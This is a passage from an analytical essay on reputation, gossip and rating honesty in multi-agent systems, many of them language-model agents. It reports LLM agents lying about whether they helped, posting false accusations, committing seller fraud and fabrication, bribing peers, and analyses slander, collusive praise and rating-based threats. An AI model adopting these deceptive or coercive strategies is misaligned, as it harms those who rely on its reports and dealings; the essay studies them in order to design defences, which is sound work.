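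The greedy agent's silence made the test easier, however, because other agents could punish it without risking a bad report. An ordinary defector could have complained about everyone who refused it. The greedy agent also couldn't change its behaviour, so the test shows that gossip can isolate a defector, but not that it can reform one.

The next experiment had two attackers that always refused, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. Because they never gave up a point, the attackers would have earned more than the regular agents if they had been treated like anyone else. But for most models, the regular agents earned more on average. Zhu and colleagues explain that capable models compared reports with one another and with their own experience, and discounted the false ones. However, they measured the difference in earnings between the two groups, which can stay positive even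 if false criticism badly harms the regular agents.

The rules of the game also limited the attackers by letting them meet each other only once, so each could get at most one favourable report from its accomplice. Truthful reports about its refusals would soon outnumber that one. Attackers that could post at any time would be harder to resist.

Some ordinary agents posted false reports too. After a donor called Jack refused to help, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent praised him for cooperating. In another run, a Qwen3 agent publicly condemned a donor for refusing when he had helped, and advised others not to help him. Neither report had an obvious benefit for the agent that posted it, so they look more like mistakes than strategy. A false accusation can still exclude an innocent agent. In a summary for general readers, Zhu and colleagues call for safeguards against false gossip and unfair exclusion.

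Allowing donors to describe their own behaviour had a larger effect than any of these. The recipient still published its report, so donors that lied risked being contradicted. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning always helped and always told the truth, and o4-mini was honest 97 per cent of the time. But cooperation fell from 94 to 15 per cent with LLaMA 4 Maverick, from 73 to 22 per cent with Kimi-K2, and from 69 per cent to zero with Qwen3. LLaMA 4 Maverick's donors were honest in only 15 per cent of rounds, the same share in which they helped. If the donors that helped told the truth, nearly all those that refused claimed to have helped.

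One Qwen3 donor explained its plan before the first round. It expected the recipient to expose it, but thought that readers might not know whom to believe while neither had a track record. Zhu and colleagues consider this short-sighted, since these agents earned much less in the end. They conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation for most models. For the other three models, the opportunity to lie undid most or all of the cooperation that gossip had produced.

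### Why the witnesses report

ALIGN's witnesses cannot choose whether to gossip. Their instructions state that they will publish a message, and the required format has one field for the tone and another for the text. Every refusal therefore leads to a report by design, so only the report's tone and content can be evidence of an agent's motives.

The agents do give selfish motives in the published notes. After the greedy agent refused to help it, a witness running on DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning chose to criticize that agent, reasoning that criticism would deter future refusals and raise its own long-term payoff. An o4-mini agent praised a donor that had helped because it thought praise would support a norm of generosity, from which it would benefit later. Both expected to gain from a more cooperative group, and neither expected others to treat it better for being a reliable witness.

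These explanations are weak evidence, because the agents were prompted to give them. Witnesses were told to choose the message that maximizes their payoff, and in the main experiments they had to justify their choice in terms of equilibrium. A model that only followed instructions would produce much the same text. The Qwen3 witness that falsely reported a helpful donor wrote, "I fulfill my role by stating clearly: Jack defected", which sounds more like a duty than a strategy.

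The explanations also conflict with the equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues use to justify the design, in which a witness earns the same whatever it writes. The explanations could still be true of real groups of language models. If early criticism convinces readers that refusing to help has consequences, the witness that wrote it might get more help later, but nobody has measured this. The greedy agent was silent but also refused to help, so its losses don't show the effect of silence alone.

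A direct test would make one helpful agent in a group of nine stay silent, or choose the tone of its reports at random, while the others reported as usual. If it received as much help as before, its reports had not been increasing the help it got. The test would need a model that doesn't always cooperate. In groups running on DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning, every agent gets help every time it is a recipient, so no report could improve its treatment.

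Without such a test, the simplest explanation is that the agents report because the prompt requires it, and that they mostly praise help and criticise refusal because people do. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation in ALIGN may rely partly on ideas about reputation and punishment that models pick up in training. In the two-way game, however, reasoning models used one of the three negative tones for only 42.6 per cent of refusals, and chat models for 38.2 per cent. Many of the witnesses to these refusals had probably just refused to help as well.

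### RepuNet: agents that choose whether to gossip

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind LR2, built RepuNet for groups of 20 language-model agents and describe it in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. After an encounter, an agent decides whether to gossip about its partner and, if so, chooses one listener from its network. The prompt is worded in favor of gossip, since it describes sharing one's view with a friend as potentially effective and constructive.

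The listener summarises the gossip and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how much of the gossip the listener heard earlier seemed unreliable. A good reputation therefore makes an agent's gossip more influential. The listener then updates the short description and the score between −1 and 1 that make up its opinion of the target.

Opinions also determine who stays in contact with whom. Agents start with no links. After meeting someone, an agent decides whether to form or keep a link for future encounters. Gossip can lead a listener to cut a link but not to form one, because agents must meet before they can link. Over time, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters, and those with bad reputations became isolated.

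Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o Mini for the main experiments and ran each of three scenarios five times. The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the second, residents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for them but useful to the community. In the third, an investor entrusted money to a partner who had promised to share the proceeds. The table shows cooperation over the last five rounds.

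| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Almost all of the improvement in RepuNet came from agents' opinions of partners they had dealt with themselves. Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only two to four percentage points, about as much as results varied between runs. In ALIGN, gossip was the only source of information about a new partner. RepuNet's agents could meet the same partners again and drop those that had treated them badly, so they needed second-hand reports less.

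The content of the gossip may also explain the small effect. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90 per cent of gossip was positive, and the agents that others discussed most had the best reputations. Praise can't create a link between agents that have never met, and it gives a listener no reason to cut one, so gossip in this system changes the network mainly when it is negative.

Ren and colleagues didn't report whether agents that gossiped more received better treatment. Because the agents chose whether to speak, a simple comparison wouldn't show whether gossiping caused any difference in treatment. Cooperative agents might gossip more and also receive more help because they cooperate.

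Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet starts with altruistic agents, so it doesn't show that selfish ones can sustain cooperation. Half of its agents were indeed described as altruistic or committed to their community, and the other half as rational and putting their own interests first. Anastassacos and colleagues needed only a fifth of the agents to be helpful for Q-learners to cooperate reliably.

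The altruists didn't help unconditionally, which weakens the objection. Without RepuNet, only 9 per cent of choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma were cooperative. If all agents played equally often, the altruists could have cooperated at most 18 per cent of the time, even if the others never did. With RepuNet, 93 per cent of choices were cooperative, so by the same reasoning the self-interested agents cooperated at least 86 per cent of the time. That minimum would be lower if isolated defectors played less often than the rest.

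Even so, the altruists may have been necessary to get cooperation started. Early in a run, an agent has no reputation to protect, and a few generous partners could teach it that cooperation is worthwhile. RepuNet did about as well with two other models, Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but those runs tested a change of model, not whether the altruists were needed. Testing that would require a population made up entirely of self-interested agents.

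## How raters exploit the channel

Zhu and colleagues designed the two attackers in ALIGN to praise each other and slander everyone else. An agent that learns from its own rewards has no such instructions, so it will settle on lying only if lies bring it more help or if it earns the same whatever it says. Which of these applies depends on the rater's relationship to the agent it rates, so the calculation for slandering a rival differs from the one for praising an ally or threatening a customer. The examples below use the same payoffs as before, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9.

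### Running down a rival

Suppose C can help only one agent and is equally likely to choose A or B. A falsely tells C that B never helps anyone. If C believes this, it chooses A for certain, so A's chance of getting five points rises from 50 to 100 per cent. If C believes the lie with probability q, A gains 2.5q points on average. Let d be the probability that others find out, and L what A then loses. The lie pays if

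2.5q > dL.

At q = 0.8, A gains two points by lying. If exposure would lead A to lose one later donation, worth 4.5 points now, lying benefits A on average as long as d, the chance of exposure, is below 44 per cent. If A would lose all future help, worth about 19.4 points, d must be below about 10 per cent.

A gains nothing from slandering B if the two don't compete for help. In the usual donation game, agents meet at random, so when C refuses to help B, A doesn't receive that help instead. A may even lose slightly, because an excluded B has no reason to help anyone, including A. A learner that maximizes its own payoff therefore has a reason to slander others only where help is scarce or where agents choose their partners.

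In evolutionary models, by contrast, agents copy those that do better than they do, so lowering B's payoff can help A's strategy spread even if A earns no more than before. If such a model predicts slander, reinforcement learners won't necessarily learn to slander.

### Accusing an agent in order to refuse it

A false accusation can also give a donor an excuse not to help. Under the standing and stern judging rules, a donor can refuse to help a bad recipient and keep its good label. So a donor that wants to save a point can first persuade everyone that the recipient is bad.

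Suppose B is about to meet A, who has always helped. If B refuses to help without an excuse, it saves one point but loses a later donation worth 4.5. If B has already spread a false story about A, and the others believe it with probability q, B loses only 4.5(1 − q) on average. B then does better by refusing than by helping if q is above about 78 per cent.

Inventing a justification for refusing to help is useless under image scoring, because any refusal gives the donor a bad reputation. Standing and stern judging fix that flaw by excusing justified refusals, which gives donors a reason to invent justifications.

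### Praise in return for praise

Suppose A and B are allies in a group of ten. They help each other, refuse everyone else, and post enough praise for each other to keep both their labels good. In every two rounds, each ally receives help once, which earns it the usual five points, and is a donor once. As a donor, it gives up a point only when it meets the other ally, one time in nine. It therefore averages 5 − 1/9, or about 4.9 points, compared with four for an agent that always helps.

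The number of allies needed to keep a good reputation without helping others depends on the rules for posting ratings. Suppose donors help anyone with at least as many good ratings as bad ones. If agents can post at any time, two allies are enough, because each can answer every complaint about the other with a compliment. If agents can rate only the partner they have just met, and the allies refuse to help even each other, they need a ring of six. Each member then meets another member, and receives false praise, in five of nine encounters. But only the four agents outside the ring still help, so a member receives help in four of nine rounds as recipient and earns about 2.2 points, much less than the four it would earn if everybody helped.

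An honest report usually brings the rater no benefit, as Zhu and colleagues' game showed. Raters who trade false praise do benefit, because each can stop praising the other if the favour isn't returned. They therefore have a stronger incentive to keep lying than an honest rater has to keep telling the truth.

### Whose side the rater is on

*Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* puts rivals and allies into one model. A has a stake s_C in the audience C and a stake s_B in the target B. A stake of 0.5 means that A gains half a point for every point the other agent gains, and a negative stake means that they are rivals. A's payoff is

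s_C × (C's payoff) + s_B × (B's payoff).

B either always cooperates or always defects, and A knows which. A tells C which type B is, truthfully or not, and C believes A. A is honest if telling the truth gives it a higher payoff than lying.

In the donation game, C is the donor, and helping takes c from C and gives b to B. If B is a cooperator, the truth leads C to help, so A is honest if s_B·b > s_C·c. If B is a defector, a lie leads C to help, so A is honest if s_C·c > s_B·b.

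The paper lists these as separate conditions, but they are exact opposites. Unless the two sides are equal, A calls either every target good or every target bad, whatever the target has done. At b = 5 and c = 1, A says "good" if its stake in B is more than a fifth of its stake in C. Even a rater that cares only about the audience is no use, because C saves a point by refusing, so the rater warns C against everyone.

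The paper covers three other games. The table uses the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift payoffs from the experiments with LR2. In the punishment game, C can give up one point to take three from B, and does so if it thinks B is a defector.

| Game between C and B | A is honest about a cooperator if | A is honest about a defector if | Can both hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | s_B > 0.20 s_C | s_B < 0.20 s_C | No |
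| Punishment | s_B > −0.33 s_C | s_B < −0.33 s_C | No |
| Stag Hunt | s_B > −0.23 s_C | s_B < 0.43 s_C | Yes |
| Snowdrift | s_B < 0.43 s_C | s_B > −0.23 s_C | Yes |

In Stag Hunt and Snowdrift, C's best move depends on what B will do, so a rater A that wants C to do well has a reason to tell C the truth about both types of B. A can remain honest even if it is a mild rival or a moderate friend of B. In the other two games, C does best in the short run by keeping its point whatever B is like.

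The model assumes that C never becomes suspicious. An audience that learns would notice if a rater called everyone bad and would stop listening. Fonseca and Peters (2018) reason that people should rely less on gossip as it becomes less accurate, though they note that no behavioural evidence yet supported this. The danger lasts until the audience catches on, which takes longer if A lies only about its few rivals and tells the truth about everyone else.

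### Lies that earn the liar nothing

Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, let reporting rules evolve in a population where lying had no effect on the liar's payoff. They simulated 100 agents, each with its own opinion of the others. Donors could help, refuse or punish. Between games, one random agent asked another about a third agent and adopted the answer.

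Each agent followed one of four reporting rules: tell the truth, call everyone good, call everyone bad, or report the opposite of what it believed. At the start, 80 per cent of agents were honest and 80 per cent helped only those in good standing. Számadó and colleagues tried 17 benefits of help, from one to five times the cost of helping, and ran each 100 times under each of four assessment rules. The table shows how many of the 1,700 runs per assessment rule still had some cooperation after 10,000 generations.

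| Assessment rule | 80% honest and cooperative at the start | 90% honest and cooperative at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 0 | 0 |
| Image scoring | 2 | 2 |
| Shunning | 89 | 105 |
| Simple standing | 96 | 107 |

Shunning gives a bad rating to anyone who deals with a bad agent, whatever they do. Simple standing also ignores the donor's action when the recipient is bad, and Számadó and colleagues think this is why the two rules lasted longer. Harsher punishment raised the number of surviving runs under shunning to 120, still only 7 per cent.

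At the end of the runs, the four reporting rules appeared in random proportions. Selection neither favored nor opposed honesty, so the share of liars drifted. If all four rules are equally common, half the agents call a good target good and half call it bad, and the same split holds for a bad target. Reports are then no more accurate than guessing.

Cooperation breaks down well before that point. If a share μ of reputations is wrong, agents can tell good from bad with an accuracy of q = 1 − 2μ, and cooperation lasts only if q exceeds c/b, the ratio of its cost to its benefit. When the benefit is five times the cost, this means fewer than 40 per cent of reputations can be wrong, and when it is 1.25 times the cost, fewer than 10 per cent.

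More gossip solves the problem when the only errors are honest mistakes, but not when agents lie. Számadó and colleagues show this with the worst kind of liar, which passes on the opposite of whatever it last heard. When most agents think B is good, these liars mostly hear that B is good and tell others that B is bad. The rarer opinion therefore keeps coming back, and the group hardly ever agrees.

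Some of the failures would have happened without lies. When the benefit equals the cost, q would have to exceed 1 for cooperation to last, which is impossible even with perfect information. The paper defines deception as misleading others to gain an advantage, but the liars in its model gain none. The simulations show an evolutionary version of the problem from the second section, which is that nothing keeps a rater honest if it earns the same for true and false reports.

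Számadó and colleagues name three conditions that could favour honesty: the rater and the audience share an interest, the rater loses more than it gains by sending false signals, or the audience can check reports against other evidence. None of these holds in a large population where nobody meets twice and raters lose nothing by sending messages. Checking also depends on the checker's honesty, because everyone else has to trust the checker's report about the rater.

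Cooperation fell when Song and colleagues let COOPER agents manipulate their ratings. This doesn't show whether lying benefited the manipulators, because cooperation could fall whether they earned more than before, earned less or merely added noise.

### Defectors that vouch for themselves

If agents help only those with a good record, a defector can gain by faking one. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) uses a simple model to show that the spread of conditional cooperation can itself favour such deception. In a population of defectors, a false record gains nothing because nobody rewards good conduct. Once most agents do reward it, a defector that passes for a cooperator gets five points from each donor and never gives up one of its own.

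Nakamaru and Kawata (2004), in *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors*, asked whether cooperators can defend themselves with rumours. Random pairs played the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each of 39 strategies combined a rule for playing, a rule for starting rumours and a rule for passing them on. The liars were defectors that announced "I'm cooperative" but did not accuse others.

The outcome depended on how cooperators handled rumours:

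- "Advisors" cooperate and start rumours about defectors. They held out against the liars even when the same two agents seldom met twice. They failed if true rumours seldom reached them and false ones spread quickly.
- "Conditional advisors" pass on a rumour only if it comes from someone who has cooperated with them. They held out even under those conditions.
- Cooperators that relied only on their own past experience lost to the liars under the same conditions.

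Honest gossip survives in this model because cooperators can use it to find and punish liars, as long as agents receive enough true rumours or are careful about their sources.

This seems to conflict with Giardini and Vilone's result that cooperation suffers when agents ignore gossip from those they think badly of. The results probably differ because the errors come from different sources. In Giardini and Vilone's model, errors were random, so a disreputable agent's gossip was as likely to be true as anyone else's. In Nakamaru and Kawata's model, the liars are also the defectors, so listeners can infer something about an agent's honesty from its conduct. But an agent that always helps and lies only about its rivals would pass the conditional advisors' test.

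Számadó and colleagues object that both successes depend on agents having enough encounters to check rumours. When Nakamaru and Kawata allowed only a few interactions per generation, the number of cheaters rose.

### Threatening a bad rating

A rater can also use a bad rating as a threat. A tells B that unless B does it a favour, A will say that B refused to help. If the audience would believe A with probability q, B expects to lose 4.5q points by refusing, so it does better to give in to any demand that takes fewer points than that. At q = 0.8, A can demand favours that take up to 3.6 points from B, although ordinary help takes only one.

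If a bad label means permanent exclusion, the limit rises to about 15.5 points. Harsher punishment therefore gives more power to anyone who can issue a false report.

A's threat works only if B expects a better rating for giving in, so A has to give that rating when B does. B also has to believe that A will carry out the threat. In a single encounter, A gains nothing by carrying it out, because B has already refused. If many later targets can see what happened to B, A has a reason to follow through. A learning agent can also make a threat credible by changing its rating policy much more slowly than B learns. B then faces what looks like a fixed rule, and its best reply to such a rule is to give in.

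Raters can also suppress complaints by threatening to retaliate. If B has cheated A, and each can rate the other, B can answer A's complaint with one of its own. A earns nothing from reporting B honestly, so A does better to stay silent if reporting carries even a 1 per cent chance of losing 4.5 points.

*Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model* (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2013) offers a way to estimate how many refusals to help can go unreported before cheating becomes advantageous. It studies agents that sometimes defect when nobody may be watching. Honest agents can keep these cheats out under a condition that resembles Hamilton's rule from biology, which says an animal should help a relative if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Here, the probability of discovering the cheat replaces relatedness. In its simplest form, the condition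 would require others to discover more than one refusal in five when help has a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. If victims witness every refusal but fear of retaliation keeps nine in ten of them quiet, others discover only one refusal in ten, and cheating is advantageous.

Online marketplaces give buyers and sellers this kind of power over each other. Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels studied retaliation in eBay ratings in a 2013 paper. In 2021, Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz reported an experiment on Airbnb in which guests and hosts saw each other's reviews at the same time. If B can't read A's review before writing its own, it can't make its rating depend on A's, so the threat of retaliation no longer works.

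Human traders are imperfect evidence about learning agents, though. An angry seller may retaliate even when it gains nothing, whereas the Q-learners in the section on costless messages would become indifferent to retaliating. People also write honest reviews without reward, out of habit or a sense of duty, and an agent trained only on its own payoff has neither. But a learner can try a threat thousands of times in slightly different forms and keep the one that works best, which few sellers have the patience to do. Language models probably resemble human traders more closely than other learners do, because they learned from human writing.

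According to Számadó and colleagues, participants in many laboratory experiments on gossip and cooperation faced only the threat of gossip, and in the experiments where people really gossiped, they had no reason to lie. But studies of everyday conflict find that people often use gossip as aggression against rivals. The high accuracy of gossip in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how raters behave when they compete.

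### Rewarding a target into a worse policy

When ratings enter the target's reward directly, as they do in LIO, a rater can exploit the target without lying, by rewarding it for acting against its own interests. *Deception in Social Learning*, a 2021 review, gives a hypothetical example from Harvest, where an agent that can hand out unlimited rewards could reward the others for no longer exploring the field and keep most of the apples for itself. The review contains no experiment of its own.

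Suppose B would pick ten apples per episode, each worth one point. A gives B 11 points per episode for staying away. B's training reward rises from 10 to 11, so it learns to stay away, and A can pick the ten apples. A gains ten points if the program creates the 11 points given to B, but loses one if the program deducts them from A's reward.

More generally, let G be A's gain from B's absence, H what B gives up, and k the share of the gift that the program deducts from A. The gift has to be slightly larger than H, so the bribe pays if

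G > kH.

When gifts are free, k = 0 and any gain is enough. When k = 1, A has to gain more than B gives up, which can happen if A picks apples faster than B or manages the field better.

Whether B loses depends on what the points are worth outside training. If they are a real payment that B can use, B comes out ahead, with 11 instead of 10. In most of these methods, though, they exist only in the training signal, so B's designers end up with an agent that gets a high reward but collects no apples.

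Deducting gifts from the giver may not be enough when habits outlast payments. Suppose A pays B for 20 episodes, until B has almost stopped trying to harvest, and B then stays away for another 200 episodes without pay. A gives up 220 points and gains up to 2,200. The less B experiments, the longer it takes to notice that the payments have stopped and that harvesting would now be better. The naive learner in Garcia Segura and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma seems to have been caught similarly, since it kept cooperating with a partner that nearly always defected.

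The review quotes a definition of deception as "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Rewarding B for staying away involves no false statement, so the review broadens the term to include persuading others that a poor strategy is in their interest. The broader definition suits learning agents, because an agent that maximizes its training reward will treat an action as good if the reward for it is large enough.

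Three years after the review, Phan and colleagues saw bribery among MATE agents, which supports the worry. Nobody had programmed the bribery, and it appeared in a system with free tokens, where the formula predicts that any gain is enough.

The review also reports that Lupu and Precup's gifting agents did best when gifts came out of the giver's own reward. The review left for future work the problem of how to let agents reject rewards from givers with a bad reputation. Being able to reject rewards would protect B from a known briber, but would also give others a reason to damage an honest giver's reputation.

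### Fraud in a market of language models

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated an online market in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Only the seller knows a product's quality before the sale. Buyers see the advertised quality, a fixed price and the seller's count of positive and negative ratings. The table shows what each kind of sale earns.

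| Product sold | Advertised as | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High quality | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality | Low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality | High quality | $6 | −$4 |

In every round, the program interviewed each seller about how it would behave in five situations, offering one honest and one dishonest answer for each. All sellers in all five runs said they would switch to low quality if this were the last round. In 63 per cent of answers, sellers said they would take a new identity to get rid of bad ratings. Only 16 per cent of answers favoured cheating during the delay before ratings became visible.

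These figures describe answers to hypothetical questions. The question about the last round told sellers that the market would close and their reputation would be deleted. The question about identities told every seller that it had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whether or not this was true. Sellers behaved less extremely in the actual runs. They took a new identity in about 11 of 100 decisions per run, and 26 per cent of the products they listed were fakes (low-quality goods advertised as high quality). In the runs Lei and colleagues used to compare market rules, fakes made up about 13 per cent of sales.

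Even so, sellers cheated without being told to. Their prompt instructed them to maximize profit, allowed them to advertise any quality, and included a worked example of the profit from a fake, but it left the choice to them. People exploit the same weakness. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu in which sellers' negative feedback rose by 44 per cent before they left the site.

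The sellers could have earned much more by cheating all the time. Buyers had so much money that every product sold, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. With $18 per round for production, a seller could make nine fakes and earn $54, or four good products and earn $16. But sellers read in their prompt that better ratings might attract more buyers and that some products might go unsold. A seller that believed this had a reason to protect its reputation, so its honesty may have come from a false belief about the market rather than reluctance to cheat.

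Lei and colleagues also tested a guarantee, which let sellers stake $8 on a product being high quality and let buyers pay $1 to challenge that claim. A successful challenge turns the $6 profit from a fake into a $2 loss, so faking earns less than honest trade if buyers challenge more than a quarter of guaranteed fakes. With guarantees available, the number of fakes sold fell from 46 to 14 per run, total seller profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain almost doubled. Guarantees did little to reduce fakes when a message warned sellers of a price war.

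All of this concerns the agents being rated. The simulation doesn't test whether raters lie, because the prompt told buyers to rate honestly to help other buyers. But buyers could have gained from lying. There were fewer products than buyers could afford, and buyers chose in random order, so a buyer that had found an honest seller would have been better off if the others avoided that seller. Each good product left for it was worth $4. A falsely negative rating would have cost nothing, and no buyer could have challenged it, because the $1 challenge applied only to sellers' claims about their products.

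## Rules that make false ratings unprofitable

A rater benefits from sending a false rating if it gains more than it loses. Designers can make false ratings less profitable by preventing ratings from affecting the rater, rewarding honest ratings more, or giving less weight to unreliable raters.

### Keeping a rater's vote away from its own chances

In the last section, A gained up to 2.5 points by telling C that its rival B never helps, because C then chose A. A selection rule is impartial if no agent's ratings can change its own chance of being chosen. Noga Alon, Felix Fischer, Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz studied such rules in *Sum of Us* (2011), for groups whose members can approve of one another. Their partition mechanism chooses one agent as follows:

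1. Toss a coin for each agent to make it either a rater or a candidate.
2. Count only the raters' approvals of candidates.
3. Choose the candidate with the most approvals.

A rater can't win, and a candidate's ratings don't count, so A gains nothing by slandering B in either role.

The mechanism wastes a lot of information. The most popular agent is a candidate only half the time, and on average only half of its supporters are raters. The winner is therefore guaranteed, on average, only a quarter of the most popular agent's approvals. Suppose everyone in a group of ten approves only of D. D wins about half the time, and otherwise the job goes to an agent with no approvals.

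Fischer and Max Klimm later found an impartial rule that guarantees half. No rule can guarantee more. Suppose two agents approve of each other. Because there is only one prize, even a lottery has to give one of them a chance of at most half. If that agent withdraws its approval, it becomes the only one with any support, but its chance of winning stays the same because its own vote can't affect it.

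Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin (2013) found a similar limit when each agent nominates exactly one other agent. No impartial rule can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that an agent nominated by everyone else wins. The losses are smaller when there are many places to fill.

Impartiality also doesn't stop allies from trading praise. If the coin makes A a rater and B a candidate, A can still praise B, and B can return the favour later.

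### Paying for ratings that predict other ratings

An impartial rule removes a reason to lie but doesn't give agents a reason to tell the truth. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser (2005) proposed paying raters for honesty even when nobody can check the facts. Their method, peer prediction, compares A's rating of B with a rating from C, another agent that dealt with B separately.

Rewarding A for agreeing with C doesn't make false ratings unprofitable. Suppose 80 per cent of agents are reliable and help nine times in ten, while the rest help four times in ten. If B refuses to help A, the probability that B is reliable falls from 80 to 40 per cent. But B still has a 60 per cent chance of having helped C, so A is more likely to match C's rating by calling B good. The conformity penalties in LR2 and COOPER can create the same incentive.

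Peer prediction instead treats A's rating of B as a forecast of C's rating. The figures above imply that C will say "good" with probability 0.85 if B helped A and 0.60 if it didn't. The program therefore sets p to 0.85 if A says "good" and 0.60 if A says "bad". It then pays A 1 − (1 − p)² if C says "good" and 1 − p² if C says "bad".

| A's rating of B | Forecast that C says "good" | Payment if C says "good" | Payment if C says "bad" |
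|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85% | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Bad | 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 |

If C is honest and B refused to help A, A earns 0.76 on average by saying "bad" and 0.70 by saying "good". If B helped, A earns 0.87 by saying "good" and 0.81 by saying "bad". A therefore earns more by being honest when C is honest, even when A expects C to disagree.

But in other equilibria the ratings carry no information. If C always says "good", A earns 0.98 by doing the same and 0.84 by saying "bad". If C always says "bad", A earns 0.64 by doing the same and 0.28 otherwise. Universal praise also earns more than honesty, which averages 0.85. Once more than about 31 per cent of raters praise everyone, an otherwise honest rater does better to say "good" after a refusal too. Learners could therefore easily drift into universal praise.

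Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013) addressed this by rewarding raters when their ratings of the same agent match and subtracting from the reward when their ratings of different agents match. If everyone always says "good", the two cancel out and raters earn nothing. In the example, honest raters' ratings match 76 per cent of the time for the same agent and 68 per cent of the time for different agents, so they earn 0.08 on average.

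The payments may also have to be large. In the table, honesty earns only 0.0625 points more than lying before rounding. If slandering a rival is worth two points to A, the program has to multiply every payment by more than 32. It can subtract a fixed amount from each payment to keep the average down, but an honest rater's payment would still vary by up to 22 points depending on what C said.

Peer prediction also needs several agents with comparable experience of B. If B helps everyone except A, C's honest praise contradicts A's honest complaint, and A loses money by telling the truth.

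### Penalties based on complaints

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that nobody can check the facts, but it uses ratings to discipline the agents being rated. Its language-model sellers write product listings and invent features to outdo competitors. Under competitive pressure, four models had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 per cent even when instructed to be honest.

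The platform sees only the share of buyers who complain, D, which includes some who complain by mistake. In each round, it lowers a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ).

Here c sets the overall severity, and τ is an allowance for mistaken complaints, about 7.5 per cent in the experiments. With λ at about 3.6, the same complaints bring a penalty 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for a seller with none. Yang and colleagues penalise trusted sellers more because they assume that buyers examine these sellers' claims less carefully, so each complaint indicates more deception.

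In the simulations, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a flat penalty and 89 per cent under the same rule without the allowance. The rule also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models.

Sellers hardly reacted to the penalty alone. Fabrication fell sharply only when a drop in a seller's reputation also triggered a note to reconsider what might have reduced its reputation and sales. For the two models that fabricated most, the penalty and note together lowered fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points compared with a neutral note and no penalty. Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. But they also report that a note shown in every round made sellers more honest even without a penalty, so the wording of the note may explain part of the effect. Language-model raters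 might similarly overlook a payment for honesty unless something draws their attention to it.

False complaints are random in this model, at a base rate of 5 per cent. A rival that pushed an honest seller's false complaint rate above 7.5 per cent would start to damage the seller's reputation, and the rule has no penalty for the rival. The damage would be greatest for the most trusted sellers.

### Trusting an agent's work and trusting its word

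A rater's influence can also depend on its record. Nakamaru and Kawata's conditional advisors judged a rater's honesty by its cooperation, so a helpful liar could fool them. In RAPS, the system described in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each language-model agent keeps separate records of how often a peer's work was faulty and how often the peer's reports about others failed a test. A good worker that slanders others can therefore keep getting work while its reports lose influence.

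When a witness reports on B, agent A compares the fault rate in the report, m_W, with its own estimate, m_A. It divides the gap by their combined uncertainty, where v_W and v_A are the variances of the two estimates:

|m_W − m_A| / √(v_W + v_A).

A rejects the report if the result is too large, unless the witness already has a good record. (The published formula counts a high failure rate as a good record, which is probably a mistake.) When A updates its opinion, it gives accepted reports less weight than its own experience.

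For example, suppose A has seen B give eight good answers and two faulty ones. All counts start at one, so A's estimate of B's fault rate is 3/12, or 25 per cent. A witness report of eight faulty answers and two good ones gives a result of 2.9, and a report of four faulty and six good gives 0.9. With a limit of 2, A rejects the first report and accepts the second.

If A has never dealt with B, its estimate is 50 per cent and very uncertain. The result then can't exceed 1.73, so A accepts any report. The test therefore doesn't protect A from lies about strangers, even though A depends on gossip most when judging them. It can also penalise honest witnesses. If B serves A well but exploits D, D's true warning fails the test and A trusts D less.

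Li and colleagues tested RAPS on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, with some agents instructed to mislead the others. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Truthful agents | Adversarial agents | RAPS without reputation | Full RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 53.6% | 86.3% |

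Reputation made a large difference, even when most agents were adversarial. But the attackers gave misleading answers to the questions, and other agents could check those answers themselves. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well RAPS handles witnesses that lie about their peers.

A witness can also build up trust before it lies. If A starts a witness's record with one pass and one failure, 20 accepted reports raise the pass rate to 95 per cent, and one rejected lie then lowers it only to 91 per cent.

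In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied attackers that do this with their answers. Several agents answer the same question without rating one another, and a program combines their answers, giving more weight to agents with good records. The program reduces an agent's weight when its current answer looks wrong or suspicious, even if its record is good. It also limits the total weight of agents that run on the same model, because their agreement isn't independent evidence.

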